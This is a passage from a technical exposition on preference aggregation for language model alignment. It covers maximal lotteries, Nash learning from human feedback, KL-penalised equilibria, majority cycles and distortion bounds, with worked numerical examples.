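They reply that, apart from exact ties, maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no clear winner. Random dictatorship uses it in almost every election. They cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. In simulations with up to 30 options, under several assumptions about preferences, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average. Language models are a less favourable case because they have far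 more possible responses, and cycles tend to become more common as options are added.

Brandl and colleagues also consider chance more acceptable when a choice is repeated, as when coworkers decide every day where to have lunch. A language model may answer similar prompts thousands of times, and it usually samples its words at random already. Over many conversations, the share of people who get each answer roughly matches that answer's probability. But a fair draw doesn't make an unwelcome answer any better for someone who asks only once.

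### Bare majorities and sudden jumps

With two responses, a maximal lottery always picks the one that more people prefer, even if the split is 51% to 49%. Random dictatorship would pick each response in proportion to its support. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison in which Fishburn and William Gehrlein found that majority rule gave higher expected voter satisfaction. For example, if 65% prefer A and everyone cares equally, always answering A satisfies 65% of people, whereas answering in proportion satisfies 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, on average. But the other 35% may care more, so a maximal lottery need not have the highest average utility.

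Cycles can also produce jumps of this kind. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which people compare three language models rather than responses. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats the other two and Model 2 beats Model 3. Among Spanish speakers, Model 1 beats Model 2, Model 2 beats Model 3, and Model 3 beats Model 1. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If English speakers are 51% of the population, Model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If their share drops to 49%, the lottery gives Models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and Model 2 the remaining 1%.

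The guarantee changes much less. If no margin moves by more than ε, the old lottery's expected margin against any response falls by at most ε. In this example, if a developer kept Model 1 after the change, it would still win 49.4% of comparisons against Model 3. When majorities are narrow, many very different lotteries are almost unbeaten. Small errors in the data therefore do limited damage, but they may still affect which users get which answer.

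Adding a penalty to the game smooths the jumps. Ma and colleagues prove that with a κ-strongly convex penalty, whose slope increases at a rate of at least κ, the equilibrium is unique and moves by at most the change in the payoffs divided by κ, in suitable units. If the penalty is κ/2 times the sum of squared probabilities and κ = 0.1, a majority of 51 to 49 gets its answer 60% of the time instead of always, while a majority of 65 to 35 still gets its answer every time. A larger κ makes the result more stable but moves it further from the maximal lottery.

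### Near-copies

A paraphrase that changes people's preferences even slightly can have a large effect. Suppose X beats Y by 50.5% to 49.5%, so X gets all the probability. Now add Y′, a rewording of Y. One percent of people rank Y′ above X and X above Y. Of the rest, half rank both versions of Y above X and half rank both below it. If the rest also split evenly between Y and Y′, then Y′ beats both X and Y by 50.5% to 49.5%. All the probability moves from X to Y′, even though 99% of people rank Y and Y′ the same way relative to X.

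Maximal lotteries therefore do not satisfy the requirement of Procaccia and colleagues that a near-copy should leave everything else almost unchanged. Under Borda, a copy can change the result merely by being present, whereas under maximal lotteries it must win more votes than the original against at least one opponent. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding versions that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. A developer can therefore sample many poor paraphrases without harm, but sampling many good ones may produce a version that tips a narrow majority.

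### More support can mean a smaller share

Maximal lotteries can also lower a response's probability when it gains support, and raise it when it loses support. Suppose that in the running example 10% of the population, a quarter of those who rank A, B, C, claim to prefer B to A. The margin of A over B falls from 0.30 to 0.10, while the other two margins stay the same. The new lottery is A 0.625, B 0.25 and C 0.125. By ranking their favourite second, these people have raised A's probability from 0.5 to 0.625 and cut the probability of C, their least favourite, by more than half.

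This happens because C's share is proportional to A's margin over B, so as that margin shrinks, the lottery gives less probability to C, the response that beats A. In reverse, the example shows a failure of monotonicity, since A's share falls when 10% of people move it from second place to first and change nothing else. A Condorcet winner, which already has all the probability, cannot lose it this way. Brandt's *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* lists maximal lotteries as free of ten well-known voting paradoxes and puts the entry for an eleventh, harm from additional support, in brackets, and the example shows that some such qualification is necessary.

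The lie that worked under Borda, moving B below C, would backfire here, reducing A's share from 0.5 to 0.375. But other lies can still help the liar. Brandl and colleagues cite Allan Gibbard's 1977 result that random dictatorship is the only rule that never rewards lying and never chooses a response when there is another that everyone prefers. Brandt and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which a lie helps only if the new lottery is more likely than the old one to give the liar the better outcome. They prove that even by this standard, no rule that always selects a Condorcet winner can rule out lies that help the liar when there are four or more options.

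However, Rémi Peyre showed in 2013 that no individual can gain by lying under maximal lotteries when there is a Condorcet winner. People who prefer another response to the winner already count as votes for that response against the winner, so a lie can weaken the winner only against responses they like less. Any new lottery then gives them something worse than the winner at least as often as something better.

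By the same standard, nobody does worse by taking part than by staying away. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more responses, no rule can always make a person strictly better off for taking part if it treats all people and all responses equally and never chooses a lottery that could be improved for some people without making anyone worse off. An annotator who sees only a few pairs would rarely know enough about the margins to benefit from lying. An organised group with access to the win rates might, but it would have an incentive to lie only where majorities form a cycle or come close to one.

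## Nash learning from human feedback: the same game played by language models

The margin game needs a full table of margins, which is impractical for a language model because it has too many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the table with a model trained to estimate any entry, and the players with two language models. Munos, Valko and colleagues introduced the method at Google DeepMind in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the first study of the underlying goal, a policy whose outputs people prefer to those of any other policy.

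### A model of preferences between pairs

The preference model takes a prompt and two responses, x and y, and estimates the win rate P(x beats y). Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses, then train it on human comparisons. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for each pair converges to that pair's win rate. The model can therefore reproduce the cycle in the running example, which no reward function can.

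In this ideal case, what a preference model learns does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. It learns the same three win rates in the running example whichever response is most common, whereas the winner under a reward model changed with the most common response. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted reward depends on how often each response appears whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the win rates. They expect preference models to be easier to keep using as a policy changes and new data arrive. With limited data, though, a preference model is less accurate for pairs that annotators rarely see.

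If one policy π competes with another policy π′, its win rate is

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(x) · π′(y) · P(x beats y),

summed over all pairs of responses. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π beats π′)

With several prompts, the win rate is also an average over prompts.

### When the result is a maximal lottery

For a single prompt, the win rate is P(π beats π′) = 1/2 + M(π, π′)/2, where M is the margin. Halving every payoff and adding a constant does not change which strategies are best, so the win-rate game has the same equilibria as the margin game. The NLHF solutions are therefore exactly the maximal lotteries.

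This equivalence assumes a fixed prompt, a finite set of responses, no KL penalty, and a policy class that contains every distribution over the responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* makes the set finite by capping response length. The condition on the policy class is harder to meet, because a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts and may be unable to produce the right mixture for each. In the extreme case, where a model can give only one answer per prompt, the running example has no equilibrium.

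The proof also has to allow for people who are indifferent between two responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* counts each of them as half a vote for each response. Developers usually see only which response an annotator selected, but these selections give the same result if indifferent annotators choose at random. Suppose 40% prefer x, 30% prefer y and 30% are indifferent. Then x wins 55% to 45%, and this 10-point margin matches the true difference between 40% and 30%.

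Showing the responses in random order prevents a bias towards the first one from distorting the result, but it does not help if indifferent people favour, say, the longer answer. If y is longer and three quarters of the indifferent people choose it for that reason, y wins by 52.5 to 47.5 and the equilibrium gives it all the probability.

### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues also study a version that keeps both players close to the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

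P(π beats π′) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

(They write τ for λ.) Moving away from the reference policy lowers a player's payoff and raises the other player's by the same amount, so the players still have exactly opposed interests.

Against a fixed opponent π′, the first player faces the same problem as in the second step of RLHF, with P(y beats π′) in place of the reward. The exact solution from RLHF therefore carries over, and the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π′)/λ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

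π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/λ).

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because the win rates that determine it are measured against the policy itself. Algorithms approach this fixed point through repeated updates.

There is only one such policy, because the formula allows only one best reply to each opponent, and in a zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy is a best reply to every equilibrium strategy of the other player. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

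With a uniform reference policy, the equilibria in the running example are:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0 (maximal lottery) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At λ = 1 the order is B, A, C, which is the Borda order. As the penalty weakens, A overtakes B, and by λ = 0.01 C has also overtaken B.

The Borda order appears because a large λ keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so that P(y beats π) is almost P(y beats π_ref). The fixed point is then approximately

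π(y)/π_ref(y) ≈ 1 + (P(y beats π_ref) − 1/2)/λ.

The last win rate is the Borda score of y against opponents sampled from the reference policy. In the example, it is 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.45 for C, counting a response as tied with itself. For λ = 1, the approximation gives them probabilities of 0.339, 0.344 and 0.317, already close to the exact values.

Halpern and colleagues show that in RLHF, the ratio of new to old probabilities follows the Borda order at every λ. In the penalised game, this ratio follows the win rates against the trained policy, which is itself moving away from the reference policy. With a strong penalty, NLHF therefore makes only small changes to the reference policy, and the result is much closer to a Borda count than to a maximal lottery.

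For small λ, the equilibrium gives a direct guarantee. Its payoff is 1/2 by symmetry, and no opponent q can push the payoff lower, so

P(π beats q) ≥ 1/2 − λ · KL(q ‖ π_ref).

In the example, KL(q ‖ π_ref) is at most log 3, so with λ = 0.01 the equilibrium policy wins at least 48.9% of comparisons against any opponent. As λ approaches zero, this guarantee approaches 50%, and if there are several maximal lotteries, the policy approaches the one with the smallest divergence from the reference policy.

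This guarantee can be very weak for a real language model. Suppose the reference policy gives one excellent long answer with probability e^(−200). A rival that always gave this answer would have a divergence of 200 from the reference policy, so the guarantee against it would be empty unless λ were below 1/400. The guarantee is strong against rivals that resemble the reference policy, but the penalised equilibrium may lose badly to answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

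### When one reward function fits the win rates

If a single Bradley-Terry model fits the aggregate win rates, the response with the highest reward beats every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It is also the Borda winner. Without a penalty, NLHF and RLHF both give it all the probability, so the game offers no advantage in this case.

With a penalty, the two methods differ even here. For the earlier pair of responses, with a win rate of 0.65 and a uniform reference policy, NLHF produces the preferred response 82% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 54% at λ = 1, while RLHF produces it 99.8% and 65% of the time. Win rates can differ by at most 1, but reward gaps have no limit, so the same λ keeps an NLHF policy closer to the reference policy. Comparing the two methods at equal λ would mostly measure this difference in scale.

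They can also disagree when the model cannot represent every distribution. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9, and whose win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose a policy must give the worst response twice as often as the best one. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, gives the worst response two thirds of the time and the best response one third of the time. Always giving the middle response has an average reward of 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons against that policy. The difference between two rewards is the log-odds that one response beats the other, so an occasional excellent answer raises the average reward more than the win rate.

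### How often majorities form cycles

Without a penalty, the case for NLHF is strongest when majorities form cycles or a reward model misses the Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how likely cycles are. They first prove that some reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of responses if and only if there is no cycle. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model may still produce a different function, as it did in the example with three colours.

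They then model a fixed number of people, at least three, ranking n responses at random. In the simplest version, impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. The more general Luce model uses weights to make some rankings more likely than others. In both, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

A cycle among poor responses does no harm if a Condorcet winner beats them all, so the probability that a winner exists matters more than the probability of a cycle. For an odd number of people m, and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a winner among n responses shrinks roughly like n^(−(m−1)/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves this probability with three people and cuts it to about a quarter with 99.

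These results depend heavily on how the random rankings are generated. Under impartial culture, every win rate in an unlimited population is exactly 50%, so chance decides every majority in a sample. In the Luce model, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a person builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight w. The win rate of x over y in an unlimited population is w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)). This is a Bradley-Terry model, which has no cycles. So if the responses are fixed and their weights differ, the cycles disappear as more people take part.

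The theorem holds the number of people fixed while the number of responses grows. Because the weights are bounded, more and more responses are nearly equal in quality, and a small panel's ranking of them depends partly on chance. This is a realistic worry for developers who have few labels per pair, but weak evidence that the majorities of a whole population form cycles. Real annotators, such as OpenAI's contractors, also agree more often than people do under impartial culture.

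Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties or a penalty, NLHF randomises if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three responses. It never mixes only two, because one would beat the other and so beat any mixture of the two. Liu and colleagues present this randomisation as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it protects minorities only by accident, because it depends on a cycle in majority preferences.

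Munos and colleagues make a related argument about stability. In their example, three groups of about equal size each care about only one of the three pairs of responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group switches the unpenalised RLHF policy from one response to another, while the equilibrium still gives each response a probability close to one third. But when majorities are narrow, the equilibrium can change just as suddenly.

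### Which payoffs respect majorities

Developers don't have to use the win rate itself as the payoff. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace it with Ψ(P(x beats y)) for some function Ψ and ask which choices of Ψ still respect majorities.

The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every win rate t below 1/2, and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2. The payoff Ψ need not increase steadily with the win rate. A preference model can therefore be wrong about the size of majorities and still lead to the right winner, as long as it gets their direction right and scores identical responses as a tie. This helps least when a majority is close to 50%, because a small error can then reverse its direction.

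When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural substitute is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. A payoff that is continuous at 1/2 keeps all the probability inside the Smith set if and only if it also treats wins and losses as mirror images:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

To see what can otherwise go wrong, suppose that three responses beat each other in a cycle by 80 to 20, and that all three beat a fourth response, D, by 51 to 49. Suppose also that a win scores its margin and a loss scores minus twice its margin. Against an opponent who chooses evenly among the cycle, a member of the cycle averages (0 + 0.6 − 1.2)/3 = −0.2, while D scores −0.04. The policy with the best worst case therefore always answers D, even though D loses to every other response.

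This matters in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee that P(x beats y) and P(y beats x) add up to 1. Changing the order of the two responses can change the model's output. Developers can restore the symmetry by running the model in both orders and averaging the two estimates of x's win rate.

The win rate t, its log-odds log(t/(1 − t)), and a payoff that depends only on which option the majority prefers all meet the mirror condition, although the last is not continuous. In the running example, log-odds payoffs give A 0.52, B 0.19 and C 0.29, while the majority-only payoff gives each option one third. Respecting majorities therefore does not determine the probabilities, and the argument for using win rates has to come from other conditions, such as population-consistency.

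Staying inside the Smith set can also be a weak guarantee. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of summarising the French Revolution, where the Smith set might be a group of good summaries. But any response that beats even one member of the set must belong to it, so a few odd comparisons can let in poor answers. The proofs by Shi and colleagues also assume that no pair is exactly tied, which they note is guaranteed when an odd number of labellers all judge every pair.

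### Why the game does not match the population's shares

If 65% of people prefer A to B, one might want the model to answer A 65% of the time. Xiao and colleagues proposed such a target in 2024, called preference matching. When the win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model with reward r, the target makes the probability of each response y proportional to exp(r(y)). With only two responses, each one's probability equals its win rate.

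Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff of the following form has this policy as its only equilibrium for every possible target. The payoff is f(p(x)/p(y)) for two different responses x and y, where p is the target policy and f is smooth, and a constant C for two identical responses. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of responses n.

A unique equilibrium that uses every response must earn the same amount against each response the opponent could name. If this is to hold for every target, shifting a little probability between two responses must preserve the equality, which leaves only

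f(s) = a + b · log s + c/s.

When we substitute this into the condition, the logarithmic term must vanish, so b = 0, and the remaining terms balance only if C = a − c(n − 1). Since C cannot depend on n, c must also be zero. Every payoff is then the same, so every policy is an equilibrium.

Without the restriction on n, the number of possible responses, the problem can be solved. Shi and colleagues give a player who chooses x against an opponent's y a payoff of n − 1 if the responses are identical and −p(y)/p(x) if they differ, where p is the target probability. With two responses and a target of 65 to 35, a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's response, −0.54 for playing A against B, and −1.86 for playing B against A. The 65 to 35 mixture earns zero against either response. This could work for a short fixed list of candidates, but a language model has an enormous and unknown number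 of possible responses.

The theorem also covers only games without a penalty, so it limits only what a payoff can do alone. If the win rates fit a Bradley-Terry model, a game with log-odds as the payoff, a KL penalty with λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy has an equilibrium proportional to exp(r(y)), which is exactly the target. Developers would not need to know n to apply this penalty, because it is the same as a bonus for randomness, apart from a constant.

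It is also unclear whether developers should want this target, because adding an exact copy of B lowers A's share to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.35 + 0.35), or 48%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Shi and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the target should be outside the Bradley-Terry model. One candidate is the share of people who rank each response first, but pairwise win rates are not enough to determine it. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every win rate is 50%, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Half the people rank A first in the first population and nobody does in the second, so no method that uses only win rates can match the shares in both.

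## How much average utility comparisons can guarantee

Pairwise win rates don't determine how many people rank each response first or what each response's average utility is. A developer who wants the response with the highest average utility therefore has to accept some loss, and the question is how large that loss can be.

### Distortion

Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy π, which is the mean of u over people and over the responses that π gives. The distortion of a training method or voting rule is the largest possible value of

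U(π*) / U(π),

where π is the policy that the method produces and π* is the best policy it could have chosen if it had known everyone's utilities. "Largest possible" covers every population the theory allows. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of what was possible.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the concept of distortion for elections among software agents. These agents usually have an exact utility for each candidate, but a voting rule uses only their rankings.

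The classical results assume that voters report complete rankings without mistakes. They also put everyone's utilities on a common scale, for example by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Otherwise, one person's utilities could dwarf everyone else's, and no rule could guarantee anything about average utility.

Even so, the results are discouraging. With m responses, every rule has a distortion of at least order √m, including randomized rules. Gölz and colleagues cite *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) as one source of this bound. An example with 100 responses shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, each with a different favourite, and all the groups rank the remaining responses in the same order. Any rule must give at least one of these favourites at most a 10% chance of being chosen. Suppose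 the people in that favourite's group value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 responses equally, at 0.01 each. The favourite then has an average utility of 0.109 and every other response has 0.009, so the rule achieves at most 0.019 on average. The favourite's utility is at least 5.7 times that, and with √m groups this ratio grows in proportion to √m.

Rules that always pick a single response do worse, with a distortion of at least order m². Plurality, which picks the response with the most first places, achieves this order. At least 1/m of people rank the winner first, and each of those people values it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m².

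The Borda count and all rules that always select a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, a result that Gölz and colleagues credit to Procaccia and Rosenschein. The following population shows why:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | W | Z | X | Y |
| 1/3 | X | Z | Y | W |
| 1/3 | Y | Z | W | X |

Z beats each of the others by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score. A maximal lottery always selects Z. But suppose everybody values their favourite at 1 and the other three at 0. Then Z is worthless to everyone, while W, X and Y each have an average utility of 1/3. The rankings would be the same if everyone liked Z almost as much as their favourite, in which case Z would be an excellent choice.

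Gölz and colleagues regard such results as a major drawback of the classical framework, because it ranks plurality, which few voting theorists recommend, above rules that those theorists respect. One common alternative treats utilities as distances in a space, so that people prefer the responses closest to them. Many ordinary voting rules then have a small, constant distortion. But this approach makes a strong assumption about preferences, namely that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y to some extent.

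### Why random choices reveal intensity

Gölz and colleagues instead allow any utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which makes choices less consistent when the options are closer in utility.

They suggest β ≈ 4.6 as an illustration. At this value, a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one in 1% of comparisons. In the population above, people whose favourite is W then choose it over Z 99% of the time, and the others, to whom both are worthless, choose it half the time. W therefore wins 66% of comparisons with Z. X and Y beat Z by the same margin, so a maximal lottery now never gives Z.

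The same effect appears with only two responses. Suppose that 51% of people value A at 0.55 and B at 0.5, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average utility of A is 0.28 and that of B is 0.745. If everyone always picks the response they like better, A wins by 51 to 49, although B is 2.7 times as good on average. If people instead choose probabilistically with β = 4.6, the first group picks A only 56% of the time, because they value the two almost equally. The second group picks B 99% of the time. A then wins only 29% of comparisons, so most comparisons favour the response with the higher average utility.

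Randomness helps here because indifferent people split their votes almost evenly and so have little influence on the result. Gölz and colleagues took inspiration from a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for a single response with probability equal to their utility for it. A response's expected share of the votes then equals its average utility, and with enough voters the best response gets the most votes.

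Comparisons would work equally well if the probability of choosing x over y were a linear function of the utilities, such as 1/2 + k(u(x) − u(y)) for some constant k. Averaging over people would then give a win rate of 1/2 + k(U(x) − U(y)), where U is average utility, and developers could calculate the difference in average utility from the win rate. Halpern and colleagues explain that this works only for linear functions. For any other function, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities, even with two responses.

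The Bradley-Terry function σ is close to linear for small differences in utility but flattens for large ones. With β = 4.6, a person whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better response 61.3% of the time, which is 11.3 points above an even split. A second person, whose utilities differ by 1, picks it 99% of the time, or 49 points above an even split, and so has ten times as much at stake but only about four times as much influence on the win rate.

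If the same person answered the same questions many times, developers could correct for this and recover that person's utilities, apart from an additive constant. But in Gölz and colleagues' model, each comparison may come from a new, anonymous person, so developers see only the average of many people's curves.

### A limit that no rule can beat

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

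D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for every number of responses, even with unlimited data.

The proof constructs a population in which every comparison is an even split, although one response is much better than the rest. Call this response a. Take β = 4.6, and suppose that 18.7% of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81.3% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Against any other response, a wins

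0.187 × 0.990 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 0.50

of comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so all of those comparisons are even splits too. Yet the average utility of a is 0.187 and that of any other response is only 0.081, which makes a 2.3 times as good.

Each comparison in this population amounts to a fair coin toss, whichever pair a person sees. The data would look the same if another response had the role of a, so no rule can use them to identify a. With m responses, any rule must choose at least one of them with probability 1/m or less, and in the worst case that response is a. For large m, the rule then achieves little more than the average utility of the other responses.

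To obtain the formula, replace 0.1 by a small utility ε, and let q be the share of people who value only a. An even split requires

q · (σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q) · (σ(βε) − 1/2).

The left side is what the enthusiasts for a add to its win rate, and the right side is what the others subtract. The ratio of average utilities is q/((1 − q)ε), which by this equation equals

(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (ε · (σ(β) − 1/2)).

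As ε approaches zero, (σ(βε) − 1/2)/ε approaches β/4, the slope of the choice curve for people who are almost indifferent. The ratio therefore approaches (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which equals D(β). At β = 4.6, D(β) is 2.35, slightly more than the 2.3 in the example.

| β | How often people pick a worthless response over a perfect one | D(β) | Share of the best average utility, 1/D(β) |
|---|---|---|---|
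| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.35 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

For large β, the limit is close to β/2. It grows with β because more reliable choices reveal less about intensity. At high β, people pick their favourite nearly every time, whether they have much or little at stake. When β is close to zero, σ is almost linear over the relevant range and the limit approaches 1.

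The running example with A, B and C is the extreme case, because everyone always follows a fixed ranking. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which D(β) gives no guarantee. The maximal lottery in that example still achieves at least a fifth of the best response's average utility, because it picks each response at least a fifth of the time. Always answering B, the response the reward model scores highest, guarantees no such fraction, because the 40% who rank A first might value it at 1 while B and C might be almost worthless to everyone.

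Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that the limit holds for any amount of data, even if the rule chooses each pair based on earlier answers, because every possible question in this population has the same 50–50 answer. The limit also holds for a policy that treats users differently, if the information it has about them is unrelated to their preferences.

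### Several comparisons per person

The argument weakens when each person makes two or more comparisons and the data show which answers came from the same person. In the example above, suppose each person compares a with two other responses and makes the two choices independently. Enthusiasts have a 98% chance of picking a both times, and the others have a 15% chance. Overall, a wins both comparisons for 31% of people, while any other response in the same position would win both for 25%, as with two coin tosses. A complex enough rule could use this difference to find a.

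Gölz and colleagues nevertheless prove the same limit for a large class of rules. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response in a majority comparison. The limit D(β) applies to any rule that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, no matter how many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count and maximal lotteries qualify because they never choose a Condorcet loser.

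The proof changes the example slightly. If the 81.3% value the other responses at 0.101 instead of 0.1, response a loses to each of them by about 49.9 to 50.1. With enough data, it becomes a Condorcet loser, so a rule in this class almost never chooses it, even though it still has 2.28 times the average utility of any other response. To beat the limit, a rule would have to favour a response that loses every majority vote because the minority who want it care much more. That might be defensible, but Gölz and colleagues call such a rule "arguably unnatural", and developers would have to explain why they had overruled every majority.

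Other work suggests that collecting slightly more information from each person can help a great deal. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that if people's utilities are weighted sums of known features of the responses, then under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough to determine how preferences are distributed in the population. Developers could then directly maximise average utility or another goal, such as the product of people's utilities, which favours responses that nobody dislikes. Halpern and colleagues also mention that the time people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. The limit D(β) therefore applies to what developers can learn from anonymous single comparisons, and collecting different data may partly overcome it.

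### Nash learning reaches the limit

Within that limit, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than Nash learning from human feedback. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D(β) for any number of responses, any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1, and any way of choosing pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. At β = 4.6, Nash learning therefore achieves at least 43% of the best average utility.

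The proof places the choice curve between two straight lines. Let d be the difference between a person's utilities for the better and the worse of two responses. The amount by which the probability of choosing the better one exceeds one half is σ(βd) − 1/2. As d increases from 0 to 1, this curve rises more and more slowly. It lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope c = σ(β) − 1/2:

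c · d ≤ σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · d

At β = 4.6, the slopes are 0.49 and 1.15. For example, a difference of 0.5 raises the probability by 0.41, which is between the 0.245 and 0.575 obtained by multiplying each slope by 0.5.

From these two lines we can derive an upper bound that holds whichever response the person prefers:

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − c · u(y)

If the person likes x at least as much as y, the tangent gives an upper bound of (β/4) · (u(x) − u(y)). Replacing β/4 by c in front of u(y) can only increase this bound, because c is at most β/4 and utilities are not negative. If the person prefers y, the left side is negative, and the lower line gives an upper bound of −c · (u(y) − u(x)), which equals c · u(x) − c · u(y). Replacing c by β/4 in front of u(x) can only increase this bound, for the same reason.

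The right side is linear in the two utilities, so averaging over people turns it into a statement about average utilities:

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(x) − c · U(y)

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the right side cannot be negative, so U(y) is at most (β/4)/c = D(β) times U(x). At β = 4.6, a response with more than 2.35 times the average utility of another must win a majority vote against it. If it is that much better than every other response, it is the Condorcet winner and a maximal lottery always chooses it.

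Nothing changes if we replace x and y with policies and average over the responses they give. Let π be the NLHF policy and π* the policy with the highest average utility. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, and π* is one of the possible opponents. Hence

0 ≤ P(π beats π*) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − c · U(π*),

and rearranging gives

U(π*) / U(π) ≤ (β/4)/c = D(β).

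Training does not require identifying π* or knowing β or anyone's utilities. The equilibrium protects against every opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. RLHF lacks this protection, and its worst case is worse.

The two bounds match exactly only when there are many responses. With β = 4.6, the construction rules out any distortion below 2.07 for 10 responses and below 2.32 for 100. With two responses, a coin toss guarantees a distortion of at most 2, because it picks the better one half the time. NLHF follows the majority in that case, and its worst-case distortion is 2.35. A coin toss is still a poor method in general, because it ignores the comparisons and its guarantee weakens as responses are added. A worst-case bound is little guide to which method does better on typical data.

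### Staying close to the reference policy

In practice, the trained policy must stay near the reference policy, so it may not be able to always give the response with the highest average utility. Distortion is then measured against the best policy within the permitted distance. In the example with two responses where B is 2.7 times as good as A, suppose the reference policy gives each half the time and the KL radius is τ = 0.1. The permitted policies give B at most 72% of the time, so the benchmark is an average utility of about 0.61, rather than the 0.745 from always answering B. NLHF reaches this benchmark because B wins the majority and the equilibrium moves as far towards B as the constraint allows.

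The guarantee D(β) holds for every radius and every reference policy. The only fact about the game used in the proof above is that the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the benchmark. This remains true if both players must choose from the same restricted set of policies, as long as the set is closed and convex.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The minimax theorem requires convexity because players may have to randomise. A closed set includes its boundary, which ensures that a best policy exists. When the set of policies is convex and closed, the game still has an equilibrium with a value of zero. The benchmark π* belongs to the set, so it is still a possible opponent. The policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy form such a set. Gölz and colleagues point out that the same proof covers other measures of distance,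 such as the χ² divergence.

Developers more often use a KL penalty. The guarantee for the penalised equilibrium π against an opponent q becomes slightly stronger if we keep the divergence of π itself, which the earlier version left out:

P(π beats q) ≥ 1/2 + λ · (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π_ref)).

If q is no farther from the reference policy than π is, the last term is not negative, so π wins at least half of its comparisons with q. The rest of the proof applies unchanged. The penalised policy therefore achieves at least 1/D(β) of the average utility of any policy at least as close to the reference policy as it is.

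This guarantee is weaker than it may seem because the benchmark depends on the policy that training produces. A very strong penalty keeps that policy close to the reference policy, and the guarantee then compares it only with other policies that are also close to the reference. Gölz and colleagues note that if they had defined distortion this way, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect score of 1. They therefore fix the radius in advance when they compare methods.

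For rivals farther away, the same inequalities give a bound with an allowance for distance:

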